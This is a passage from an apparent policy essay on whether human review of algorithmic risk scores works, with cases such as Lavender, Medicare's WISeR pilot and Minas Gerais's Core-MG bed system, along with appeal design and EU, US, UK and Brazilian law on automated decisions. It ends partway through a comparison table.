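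Only a few cases support the claim that reviewers lend legitimacy to bad systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if judges may consider it only when it doesn't change the sentence. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

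The clearest case of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said the failure was "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

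These cases show that officials use human review as a defence. It's harder to show that they would have abandoned or improved the systems without a reviewer, and Green makes no comparison with systems that lacked one. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made its permission depend on the judges' discretion. But England put 1.7 million people on its shielding list without a doctor approving each name first, so a government doesn't always need a sign-off to get a system accepted. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system publicly before they use it.

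### What has been tried to improve reviewers

Explaining the score is the most popular remedy, but the results are poor. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes, some of which included a recommendation from a machine-learning model. When the recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, including one where the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its errors.

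The EDPS reports a more encouraging finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), that people value explanations most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and they have something to gain from a right answer, and that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. A list of 40 weighted factors mainly makes an assessment look thorough, but if the explanation is "high risk because of two hospital admissions in March", a doctor can look up the admissions.

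Reviews have worked better when reviewers were asked for their own judgement before they saw the score. Green cites two studies in which prompts of this kind improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, who found that wrong outputs swayed people less if they had already made a judgement.

Judging cases without seeing the algorithm's score takes longer. If each unaided judgement takes six minutes, a reviewer with 200 cases and an eight-hour day could finish only 80. She could instead judge a random 20 unaided first, which would take two hours and leave two minutes for each of the other 180, down from 2.4. This would give the agency a steady sample of her unaided judgements. The AP recommends comparing such judgements with the algorithm's output to test whether reviewers have enough room for discretion.

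Many agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green lists this among the measures that still need evaluating. The requirement may deter careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the quickest way to clear a case. The AP expects reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. What reviewers are asked to write probably matters too, because it is easy to type "score appears appropriate" without opening the file but hard to name a persuasive fact from the case without reading it.

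Training helps somewhat, but Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Research cited by the EDPS suggests that letting trainees experience the system's failures directly, rather than just warning them that failures occur, can reduce the bias. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that nobody yet knows what the training for benefits staff should look like.

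Holding reviewers personally accountable had no significant effect in the experiment with pilots, and it could backfire, depending on what the employer wants. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre involving 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If an agency wants cases closed quickly, reviewers who are more answerable to it may just close them faster.

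The EDPS also recommends having a second person check important decisions. If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors independently, together they catch 91 percent. They won't be independent if both start from the same score and the same sparse case file, or if the second can see that the first has approved. The flight-simulator crews did no better than people working alone, so the real gain may be small. In one version the EDPS describes, each person decides without knowing the other's answer, which at least keeps the second from copying the first.

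Agencies can also test reviewers with planted errors. Airport scanners already insert fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately show the screener whether she caught them. The AP proposes something similar, which it calls mystery shopping. The reviewer in the earlier example saw a wrong score only about once every 50 working days. With one planted error a day, she would see 50 more in that time, and her agency could measure how many she catches. A precise estimate would take time, because if she caught 14 of the first 20, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. The agency would also have to keep the invented files from tying up real beds and patrol cars, and reviewing each one would take time away from real cases.

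### Lavender: a check that could catch one kind of error

An extreme account of a hurried sign-off comes from war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, as many as 37,000 at one point. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and described his role as a stamp of approval.

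According to the report, the main check in those 20 seconds was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters were men. An officer could therefore catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to a militant group. The sources said that roughly 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were errors of some kind. The army reportedly got that figure by checking a sample of several hundred names, and then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. On this account, the officers had authority and probably competence, but hardly any time and no independent information about whether the target was a militant.

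The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. The two accounts can't both be right about what officers did. Outsiders have anonymous testimony and a description of official procedure, which officers may not have followed. A log of which records each officer opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute if the army kept one and let independent investigators see it.

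### WISeR: a clinician's sign-off and a contractor's savings

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. It is relevant here because the government's main assurance about it is that a clinician signs off, although it isn't emergency care and the patients aren't competing for a fixed number of places.

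Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed approval before giving Medicare patients certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* puts the number of people covered at about 6.4 million. One private contractor in each state uses AI to screen the requests and keeps a share of the money Medicare saves. A doctor can skip the request, but the contractor may refuse payment after the treatment, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the scheme.

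Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, has said the purpose is "not to deny care". CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes another official, Abe Sutton, as saying the model should reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". There is a real problem to solve, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700 percent in two years. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is never used to deny care, only to automate approvals.

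Automation bias can still occur when software approves the easy requests and a clinician reviews the rest. She knows the software didn't approve the requests she sees, so she may assume from the start that something is wrong with each one. For this kind of problem, the AP suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume it selected every case they see.

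The payment scheme adds a second worry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treatment costs $1,000 and the contractor keeps 10 percent of savings. The contractor earns $100 if the patient goes without it and nothing if she gets it. The clinician's salary may not depend on these savings, but the hiring and lending professionals in the European study tended to favour their employer's interests even without a bonus for each decision.

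The Washington Post and The Seattle Times, as relayed by HEALTH CARE un-covered, reported long delays. In Ohio, a urology group executive estimated that approval requests took two weeks instead of the intended 72 hours. Doctors in Arizona spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with another doctor about a refusal, then waited weeks for the conversation. A patient in Washington waited over two months for a treatment that let him walk without pain. CBS News reported that a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma spent ten hours on the road because he learned only on arrival that his usual injection now needed approval.

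The government's own records support this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them and released about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the EFF that they show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. The EFF opposes the scheme, but some of its evidence comes from the officials running it. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six contractors for information or a plan to correct their problems, which included late responses and technical failures.

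Denials are harder to interpret. Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62 percent of requests were approved on the first try. The other 38 percent could include requests with missing paperwork as well as those refused on medical grounds. A research letter in the medical journal JAMA, also described by TechTarget, found that use of the targeted services fell by about 20 percent compared with other states, while use of services that didn't need approval didn't change significantly. So WISeR probably reduced treatment, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost treatment had been wasteful. Financial savings are even harder to attribute to the pilot because, on the day it began, Medicare also cut what it pays for skin substitutes across the country, which it expects to save nearly $20 billion a year.

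These figures can't be used to tell whether the clinicians' review was real. A two-week wait might be due to careful reading or a broken website. To show whether the review was real, Medicare would have to publish how often clinicians approved a request that the software hadn't, how long they spent on each request, and how many refusals were reversed after the patient's doctor got through by phone.

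In June, members of Congress wrote to Oz demanding more data. The pilot is due to run through 2031. Speakers on the law firm Holland & Knight's podcast *What WISeR Means For Healthcare Providers, Patients And Policymakers* (2026), dated 4 November, were still debating whether the pilot could reduce fraud and waste without delaying needed treatment.

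## Appeal when a decision takes hours or minutes

The Arizona doctors could challenge a Medicare contractor's refusal, but they waited weeks to argue their case, and an appeal that slow would be useless to someone who needs an intensive-care bed tonight. An appeal lets the person affected, or someone acting for them, have a decision reviewed and changed. How much it helps depends on how well each of several successive steps works.

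Suppose the police rate a woman as low risk after she reports her former husband. She first needs notice, which means learning that she has a rating and what it is. She needs reasons, for example that the police recorded him as having no weapon. She needs a way to correct that record, because he bought a shotgun in March. Somebody with the power to raise her rating has to review it, and the new rating has to take effect before he reaches her. If any of these five parts of an appeal is missing, the other four may not help her.

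In an emergency, the person affected often can't appeal the decision herself. A patient with a breathing tube can't dispute her score, so a relative or the doctor treating her must be able to do it for her.

### Review now and compensation later

Real-time review tries to change a decision while the change can still help, whereas compensation pays for the harm afterwards. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) describes a case in Juiz de Fora, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, that involved both. In October 2022 a woman with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer, was in a local emergency unit that had no cancer specialists. Her family went to court, and on 30 October a judge gave the state and the city 24 hours to get her into a hospital. They didn't, and she died in the emergency unit on 6 November. The state court later ordered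 compensation.

In 2026 the state's Court of Justice (TJMG) upheld an award of damages to her four children but reduced it from R$50,000 to R$35,000 each, for a total of R$140,000. The state and the city can still appeal.

The family's first case was a successful appeal by most standards. A judge agreed with them and set a short deadline. The state and the city said afterwards that the public system had no free beds or specialists and that bureaucracy had got in the way. The TJMG rejected this as a defence against paying damages. But a review can only move a patient up a queue, and she still has to wait if there is no suitable bed.

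Compensation can help reduce the shortage, since a government that has to pay for such deaths has more reason to fund beds. But it doesn't help the patient, and it also depends on notice. A court had ordered the transfer of these children's mother, so they knew that the authorities had failed to carry it out. A family that never hears of a low score is unlikely to sue over it.

### People who never learn of a low score

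An agency that rations protection often sends no refusal, so the people it turns down may not know there is a decision to dispute. A bank that turns down a loan has to tell the applicant. A woman whom VioGén rates as low risk still gets an interview and some follow-up calls, and she may well think the police do the same for everyone. More than a third of the women Eticas interviewed in Spain had never learned their risk level. A veteran who falls just outside REACH VET's top 0.1 percent gets no phone call, so nothing tells him that a decision was made. England wrote to the people whom QCovid added to its shielding list, but not to those just below the threshold.

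Notice tends to reach the people the model has selected for help, while people it may have missed receive no decision they could contest.

Telling everybody their score would close this gap, but the reviews would take many hours. In the earlier invented police case, the model left 89,979 people unflagged, and six of them would be killed. Suppose the police inform all of them, 2 percent ask for a review, and each review takes an hour. About 1,800 people would ask, and their reviews would take about 1,800 hours. Even if the six were ten times as likely as the others to ask, we would expect only about one of them to do so. Reviewers would also find people in danger of less serious attacks, but the same hours could be used for many home visits instead.

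A notice that gives only the risk level can also do harm. The words "low risk" may reassure a woman who has good reason to be afraid, and the man she reported might open a letter sent to her home. It would be safer for the officer to tell her in person, before she leaves the station, what her level is, which answers led to it, and what protection comes with that level and the next one up. She could then point out any wrong answer right away. This conversation takes a few minutes and covers the first three parts of an appeal.

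Agencies can also review scores without waiting for a complaint. Spanish police must reassess a woman's risk after any new incident. An agency could similarly require a review whenever new facts come in or a professional who has met the person disagrees with the score.

### What Core-MG computes

Core-MG, which allocates hospital beds in Minas Gerais, shows what can happen to a patient whose family does know the score. Most of the state's 21 million people depend on the SUS, Brazil's public health service. When a hospital can't treat a patient, its staff ask the state to find a bed elsewhere. From 2006 they did this through SUSfácil, which doctors in 13 regional centres used to choose the receiving hospital, according to *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, an October 2025 article from the state government's news service, Agência Minas. At that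 point the state was still gathering technical requirements for the replacement. It switched to Core-MG on 19 May 2026.

Two articles from June 2026 explain how the new system works, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* and Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*:

1. Hospital staff enter the patient's clinical details in mandatory fields, following set protocols.
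2. Core-MG turns these into priority indicators and makes a first classification by severity.
3. Regulating physicians, doctors who decide on transfers from a distance, reassess each request. They consider clinical criteria, severity, the kind of care the patient needs and which suitable beds are free.
4. The system searches for a bed, with the help of a map that the state updates three times a day.
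5. A doctor at the receiving hospital looks at the patient's test results and accepts the transfer.

On this account a doctor can overrule the computer. Two months before the launch, the state's health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, also said in Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões* that AI organises the information and doesn't replace the physician. But the doctor at the patient's bedside can't overrule the computer. Bedside doctors didn't have the final say under SUSfácil either, because the regional centres chose the destination. None of these articles gives the score's formula or scale, or explains how a bedside doctor who disagrees with the score can get the case reviewed.

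The state says it has more than 200 regulating physicians, and by mid-June it was receiving about 4,500 requests a day. If 200 doctors each work five eight-hour days a week, they have about 15 minutes for each request. That is enough time to read a file once with some care, but if a patient is getting worse, someone needs to read the file again.

### The death of Rebeca Molina

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, went into hospital on 2 June with what doctors believed were gallstones. She ended up in a small hospital in São João Nepomuceno. According to Spider's Web's *Algorytm uznał, że pacjentka nie potrzebuje OIOM-u. Pięć dni później zmarła*, she began to lose feeling in her arms and legs, had a haemorrhage and needed a breathing tube. On 6 June the state found her an intensive-care bed in Oliveira, about 300 kilometres away. A private plane took her there, and she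 died a few hours after arriving.

Her twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, is a lawyer and told the broadcaster MG1 what the family thinks went wrong. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* relays her account that Molina's condition warranted a 10 but Core-MG allowed only a 6.8, so patients with a 6.9 or an 8 went ahead of her. Furtado said that doctors had lost the autonomy to decide whether a patient is seriously ill, and that the hospital kept entering test results but the score didn't rise. Translations of her account differ on whether the score stayed the same despite those results or because of them. If it was because of them, the tests suggested that Molina was less ill than she appeared.

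The state health department replied that staff had registered Molina in the system immediately and widened the search to other regions and to private hospitals. It said Core-MG hadn't changed the medical criteria or transfer procedures, that more than 200 physicians oversee the assessments, and that a transfer depends on finding a bed that suits the patient's clinical needs.

Nobody has shown that Core-MG caused Molina's death. The figures 6.8 and 10 come from her family, and the state hasn't published her record. Even with a 10, she might have waited if no suitable bed was free. An earlier transfer might not have saved her. Her death certificate gives septic shock, and doctors were also considering botulism, a rare form of poisoning that causes paralysis. If she had botulism, the delay in recognising it could have mattered as much as the delay in finding a bed. The woman with leukaemia died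 waiting under the old system, so long waits in Minas Gerais didn't begin with the new one.

The state probably has records that could narrow this down. They would show how her score changed from hour to hour, what the regulating physicians did each time, which intensive-care beds became free between 2 and 6 June, and the scores of the patients who got them. If several suitable beds went to patients scored between 6.8 and 10, the family's account would look much stronger. If no suitable bed became free, the score could hardly have made a difference.

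Reports also differ on what the family filed. IBTimes UK says the family is suing, but the only legal step it describes is an urgent attempt to force the transfer while Molina was alive. Gizmodo and Spider's Web describe the same attempt. None of the three names the court, reports a ruling or identifies a claim for damages after her death.

| Part of an appeal | What the public accounts show in Molina's case |
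|---|---|
| Notice | The family knew her score, at least by the time they spoke to MG1 |
| Reasons | Nobody has explained publicly how Core-MG arrived at 6.8 |
| Correction of data | The hospital kept entering test results, but the family says the score stayed the same |
| Review by someone who can change the result | The state says physicians oversee the assessments, but not what they did with hers |
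| A result in time | A bed came on 6 June, and she died within hours of reaching it |

Her case suggests that the right to add data isn't much use if the score doesn't account for that data. A form designed around common emergencies might not have a field for a sudden loss of feeling in the limbs. Every entry can then be correct and the score still wrong, and only a person who can raise the score by hand can help.

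### What the courts and the legislature could find out

Prosecutors had tried to stop Core-MG before Molina fell ill. According to Estado de Minas (2026), they argued that the state should have replaced SUSfácil gradually and that it had no automatic way to transfer the existing records. On 22 May, three days after the launch, Judge Wenderson de Souza Lima ordered the state to suspend Core-MG and bring SUSfácil back. Within a week, the president of the TJMG suspended that order at the state's request. *Prefeitura cobra Estado após mudança em sistema de regulação provocar superlotação* (2026) reports that the president saw no concrete proof of a general collapse in care and thought switching back at once could cause more instability. Core-MG was therefore still running when Molina entered hospital on 2 June.

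The worry about switching back was reasonable, because two abrupt changes in two weeks might well have been worse than one. The demand for proof is hard to meet, since most of the evidence would be inside the state's platform. At a hearing in the state legislature on 1 July, prosecutors said they couldn't see some of the platform's indicators, including the number of patients who had died waiting for a bed (*Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*, 2026).

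Two weeks earlier the state had announced that deaths were down 36 percent from the same period of the previous year. It also reported shorter average waits, although daily requests had risen from about 2,500 to 4,500. If these figures are right, Core-MG may have saved many lives. But the announcement doesn't explain whose deaths the state counted, and outsiders can't check the figure without the data the prosecutors were asking for. The state's earlier figures, from the first two weeks, show that requests rose by 17.6 percent and admissions by only 6.1 percent, even though the admissions figure includes patients carried over from the old system.

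Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating physician who used to coordinate SUSfácil in the Belo Horizonte area, told the hearing that doctors like him had no part in developing the new tool and got too little training before it started. He also said the system had sent some patients to hospitals that weren't equipped to treat them. A prosecutor, Josely Ramos Pontes, had heard that staff struggled to register people who had no identity documents. Until they are registered, these patients have no score to appeal against. Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, replied that staff can register such patients and promised to look into the reports. She also acknowledged that people with mid-level qualifications had at times done work connected with allocating beds, but said the system no longer works this way.

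The city of Juiz de Fora sued the state on 9 June. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports that the city wants the state to restore the normal flow of patients and investigate the effects of the change. The city says that more than 700 people had reached its hospitals outside the usual channels in the preceding days, and that the new system sends patients to more distant cities, where their families can't easily follow. The state declined to comment on the case, and no ruling appears to be public. A ruling for the city would come too late for patients who were waiting for a bed in June.

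### Whether an emergency leaves time to appeal

Hospitals have serious reasons not to allow appeals when beds or ventilators run short. Holding a bed empty during an appeal leaves somebody without treatment for as long as the review lasts. Each successful appeal pushes another patient down the list, and that patient's family may appeal in turn, so the order might never be settled. The people qualified to hear appeals are also the ones most needed on the wards. These reasons would imply that the first decision has to be final and that complaints should wait until the emergency is over.

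New York State's 2015 guidelines for rationing ventilators in a severe flu pandemic allow a limited form of appeal despite the time pressure. A triage officer or committee, rather than the treating doctor, decides who gets a ventilator. They rely mainly on SOFA, a score of how badly six organ systems are failing, and reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours. The guidelines recommend letting the patient or someone acting for them object before a decision takes effect, but only to procedural mistakes, such as overlooking a clinical criterion. Other objections go to a periodic review of past decisions, which can correct the practice for later patients.

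The University of Pittsburgh published a similar model policy in 2020. A family can challenge an initial refusal by claiming that the triage team miscalculated the score, and the team then recalculates it. If the team wants to take a ventilator away from a patient, the family can appeal to a separate committee, which can meet by phone.

Limiting the grounds for appeal answers much of the argument against appeals. Checking a SOFA score against results already on file takes minutes. The limit also prevents the endless appeals that could follow from disputes over who deserves a ventilator, because a record contains a limited number of errors. But a patient can't object to the rule itself, even if it is unfair to people like her. These plans also aren't proof that fast appeals work. New York didn't put its guidelines into effect when covid-19 arrived, so they provide no data on how many mistakes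 such an appeal would catch.

Whether a review is worth the wait depends on four quantities. It pays when

p × d × b > c

Here p is the share of decisions that are wrong, and d is the share of those wrong decisions that the review catches. The gain in survival from correcting a wrong decision, minus the loss to the patient who is displaced, is b. The harm from the delay, averaged over all the cases under review, is c. This is the same test as the earlier one for a dispatcher reconsidering a decision, except that it also counts the loss to the displaced patient.

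Suppose 8 percent of decisions are wrong and a review catches half of them. Suppose also that getting the bed raises a wrongly refused patient's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, while losing it lowers the other patient's chance by 20 points. The net gain, b, is then 0.4.

0.08 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.016

The review is worthwhile as long as the delay lowers patients' average chance of survival by less than 1.6 percentage points. If each hour of waiting lowers it by 0.4 points, the review can take up to four hours. If each minute lowers it by five points, as in the earlier dispatcher example, the review can take only about 19 seconds.

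Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overturn 2 percent of the correct decisions and each of these reversals loses 40 points, the permissible loss from delay falls from 1.6 points to about 0.9.

A hospital can improve these odds by reviewing fewer cases. If it reviews only those in which the bedside doctor objects to the score, and 30 percent of those scores are wrong, the same calculation allows a delay of six points. Most other patients wouldn't have to wait. The hospital can also give the free bed to whoever is first on the list during the review, so that no bed stands empty. A successful appeal would then affect who gets the next bed. The appellant may miss a bed she should have had, but she would also have missed it without an appeal.

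Core-MG is a poor example of an emergency with no time for appeal, because Molina waited about four days for a transfer. A second regulating physician could have phoned the hospital and gone through her score while the search for a bed continued. This would have delayed other patients' treatment only by the time it took that physician away from their files. The argument against appeals applies much better when two patients need the same ventilator within the next ten minutes.

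### Court orders and the rest of the queue

A judge who orders a hospital to admit one patient sees that patient and her doctor's report, but not the patients she will move ahead of. In the earlier example, 40 patients compete for 20 beds and each has a 50 percent chance. If four of them get court orders, the other 36 compete for 16 beds, and their chance falls to 44 percent even though their illness has not changed. If all 40 got orders, each would again have a 50 percent chance, and the only difference would be the legal costs.

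TJMG's *Internações em leitos de Unidade de Terapia Intensiva (UTI)* (2023), a technical note to judges, advises them to look at a reasoned medical report or the patient's registration in the bed system before ordering a transfer and, if time allows, to hear from the centre that allocates beds. They should also consider whether staff and beds are available, how other patients' needs compare, and whether the patient is in the right place on the list. The note acknowledges that judges lack the specialist knowledge needed to run intensive-care beds, and it recommends a direct channel through which they can get information from the health authorities.

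This is sensible advice, although it seems to conflict with the same court's ruling in the leukaemia patient's case that a shortage of beds didn't excuse the state. The two can be reconciled, because a court deciding whether to order a bed for someone now has to consider everyone else who needs one, whereas damages come out of public funds and don't take a bed from another patient.

Whether an order takes a bed from someone else also depends on where the bed comes from. In January 2020 Brazil had 22,844 intensive-care beds in the public system and 23,004 in private hospitals. The private sector had 4.9 beds per 10,000 of its patients, compared with 1.4 in the public system. If an order makes the state rent a private bed that would otherwise have been empty, nobody in the public queue moves down. In the example above, this raises b from 0.4 to 0.6, and a delay of up to 2.4 points is acceptable.

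The fairness objection is that court orders go to families who know a lawyer, and it is hard to dismiss in Molina's case because her sister is a lawyer. Most patients in a small-town hospital have no such relative, and if she couldn't get a transfer in time, their families would probably do no better. Brazil has public defenders for people who can't pay, and a public body can also sue on patients' behalf. In January 2021, when covid-19 was overwhelming hospitals in the Amazonian city of Manaus, Informe Manaus reported that the town of Presidente Figueiredo, 110 kilometres away, had sued the state of Amazonas. A judge gave the state 24 hours to move seven of the town's patients to intensive-care beds in Manaus and set a daily fine of R$10,000 per patient, payable by the governor and the health secretary. The seven patients didn't need their own lawyers, but nobody in the case represented the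 people already waiting in Manaus.

An appeal inside the hospital system is fairer because it needs no lawyer, but it still favors patients who have someone to object for them. Suppose Core-MG scores 50 patients too low in each of two groups. In one group 40 percent have a doctor or relative who objects, and in the other 10 percent do. If half the objections succeed, the first group gets ten corrections and the second gets two or three. Each correction is right, but the gap between the groups grows, and some of the patients who lose a bed because someone else's score was corrected will come from the group that objects less. The state could narrow the gap by having its physicians recheck a random sample of low scores that nobody has contested.

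Abolishing appeals would treat the two groups alike, but it would leave all 100 errors in place. It would be better to change what families with lawyers can win. Unless a spare bed can be rented, a judge could order a physician who hasn't seen the case to reassess the patient's score within an hour. The bed would then go to whoever ranks first. Going to court would help a patient only if the system had scored her too low, by moving her up to her correct place.

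## What the law requires and who answers for a death

A patient can get a judge to order a review of her score only if a law entitles her to one. Much of the law on automated decisions applies only if a computer made the decision, and agencies usually say that a doctor or police officer made it. If the patient dies, uncertainty about who or what made the decision also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for her death.

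### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Decisions that use health data also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. So a government can automate triage under Article 22, but it needs a law that protects the patients.

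An agency could try to stay outside Article 22 by having an official approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores work, kept the details secret, and said that the lenders who used its scores made the decisions. A German court had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody could explain the score to the woman, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

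It is less clear what the SCHUFA ruling means for Spain's VioGén. *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* (García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, 2023) describes the system as fully automated in practice, because officers seldom change its risk levels. But an officer who reviews the scores carefully and one who checks nothing can both leave 95 percent of them unchanged, and the ruling doesn't settle whether both "draw strongly" on the score.

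The GDPR also doesn't govern how police prevent and investigate crime. A separate EU directive from 2016 covers that work, and it requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The wording is close enough to the GDPR's Article 22 that a court might well apply the SCHUFA reasoning to it. Even then, Spain could keep VioGén as long as its law let a woman ask for someone to reconsider her risk level.

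In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a copy of the formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. Saying how the result would have changed with different data might be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

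A woman whom the police have rated as low risk might learn from such an explanation that her level would have been medium if the officer had recorded a gun. She could then tell them that there is one. But the ruling interprets the GDPR's right of access, and the version in the police directive doesn't cover the logic of an automated decision. European law therefore gives people a clearer right to an explanation when they apply for a phone contract than when they ask for police protection.

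### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, should eventually narrow that gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen and the Swedish dispatch score seem to fit. The list also includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is a fair description of VioGén.

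VioGén may still fall outside the act. The act counts a system as AI if it infers how to turn inputs into outputs, but not if it only follows rules written entirely by people. VioGén adds up fixed weights that its developers took from research, so lawyers could argue either way. It would be odd if a ministry could avoid the act's duties by choosing a cruder formula, since a wrong score harms a woman just as much however the software produced it.

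Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An operator must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The act doesn't mention giving them time to read the file, though "support" could include it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act and A Proposed Standardization* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) raises much the same objection to the article as Green does to human oversight in general.

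Two other duties could help more. The first requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses most high-risk systems. The body must state who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and how anyone can complain. Because this happens before any patient gets a score, a committee can still change the threshold.

The other is a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for its main elements and the role the system played in it, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when an official genuinely made the decision. But a woman would need to know that the police had rated her before she could ask for an explanation.

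An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it is presumably delayed too. The act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, so an army in the EU could use a targeting system like the one reported in Gaza without meeting any of these requirements.

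### The United States, Britain and Brazil

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines an AI use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. "Principal basis" resembles SCHUFA's "draws strongly", so an official's sign-off doesn't by itself exempt a system from the rules.

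The memorandum gave federal agencies a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing and monitoring their effects, training operators, and providing human oversight. Agencies must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that doesn't comply has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These rules seem clearly to apply to the suicide-prevention programme REACH VET and the Medicare pilot WISeR. They don't apply to Allegheny County's child-abuse tool, because the memorandum binds only federal agencies. The memorandum is an instruction to officials, so a later administration can withdraw it, and a veteran probably couldn't enforce it in court.

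Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation. The act generally permits such decisions, as long as the person is told about them and can respond, have a human intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. In 2021, England used health records to add people to its shielding list without a doctor approving the additions beforehand. Under the new rules, this would probably need a legal basis and a substantial public interest, and a pandemic would presumably meet the public interest requirement.

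In Brazil, Article 20 of the data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means. The original 2018 version required a human to conduct the review. An amendment removed that requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. The review could therefore also be automated. An AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would add a right to human review for high-risk systems. Patients ranked by Core-MG in Minas Gerais would have trouble using Article 20, because the state says that physicians reassess every request.

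The differences between these laws show up most clearly when an official has approved a person's low score without reading the file.

| Law | What the person could claim |
|---|---|
| GDPR, for example against a hospital | The protection of Article 22, if a court finds that the official drew strongly on the score |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | An explanation of the decision and of the system's role in it |
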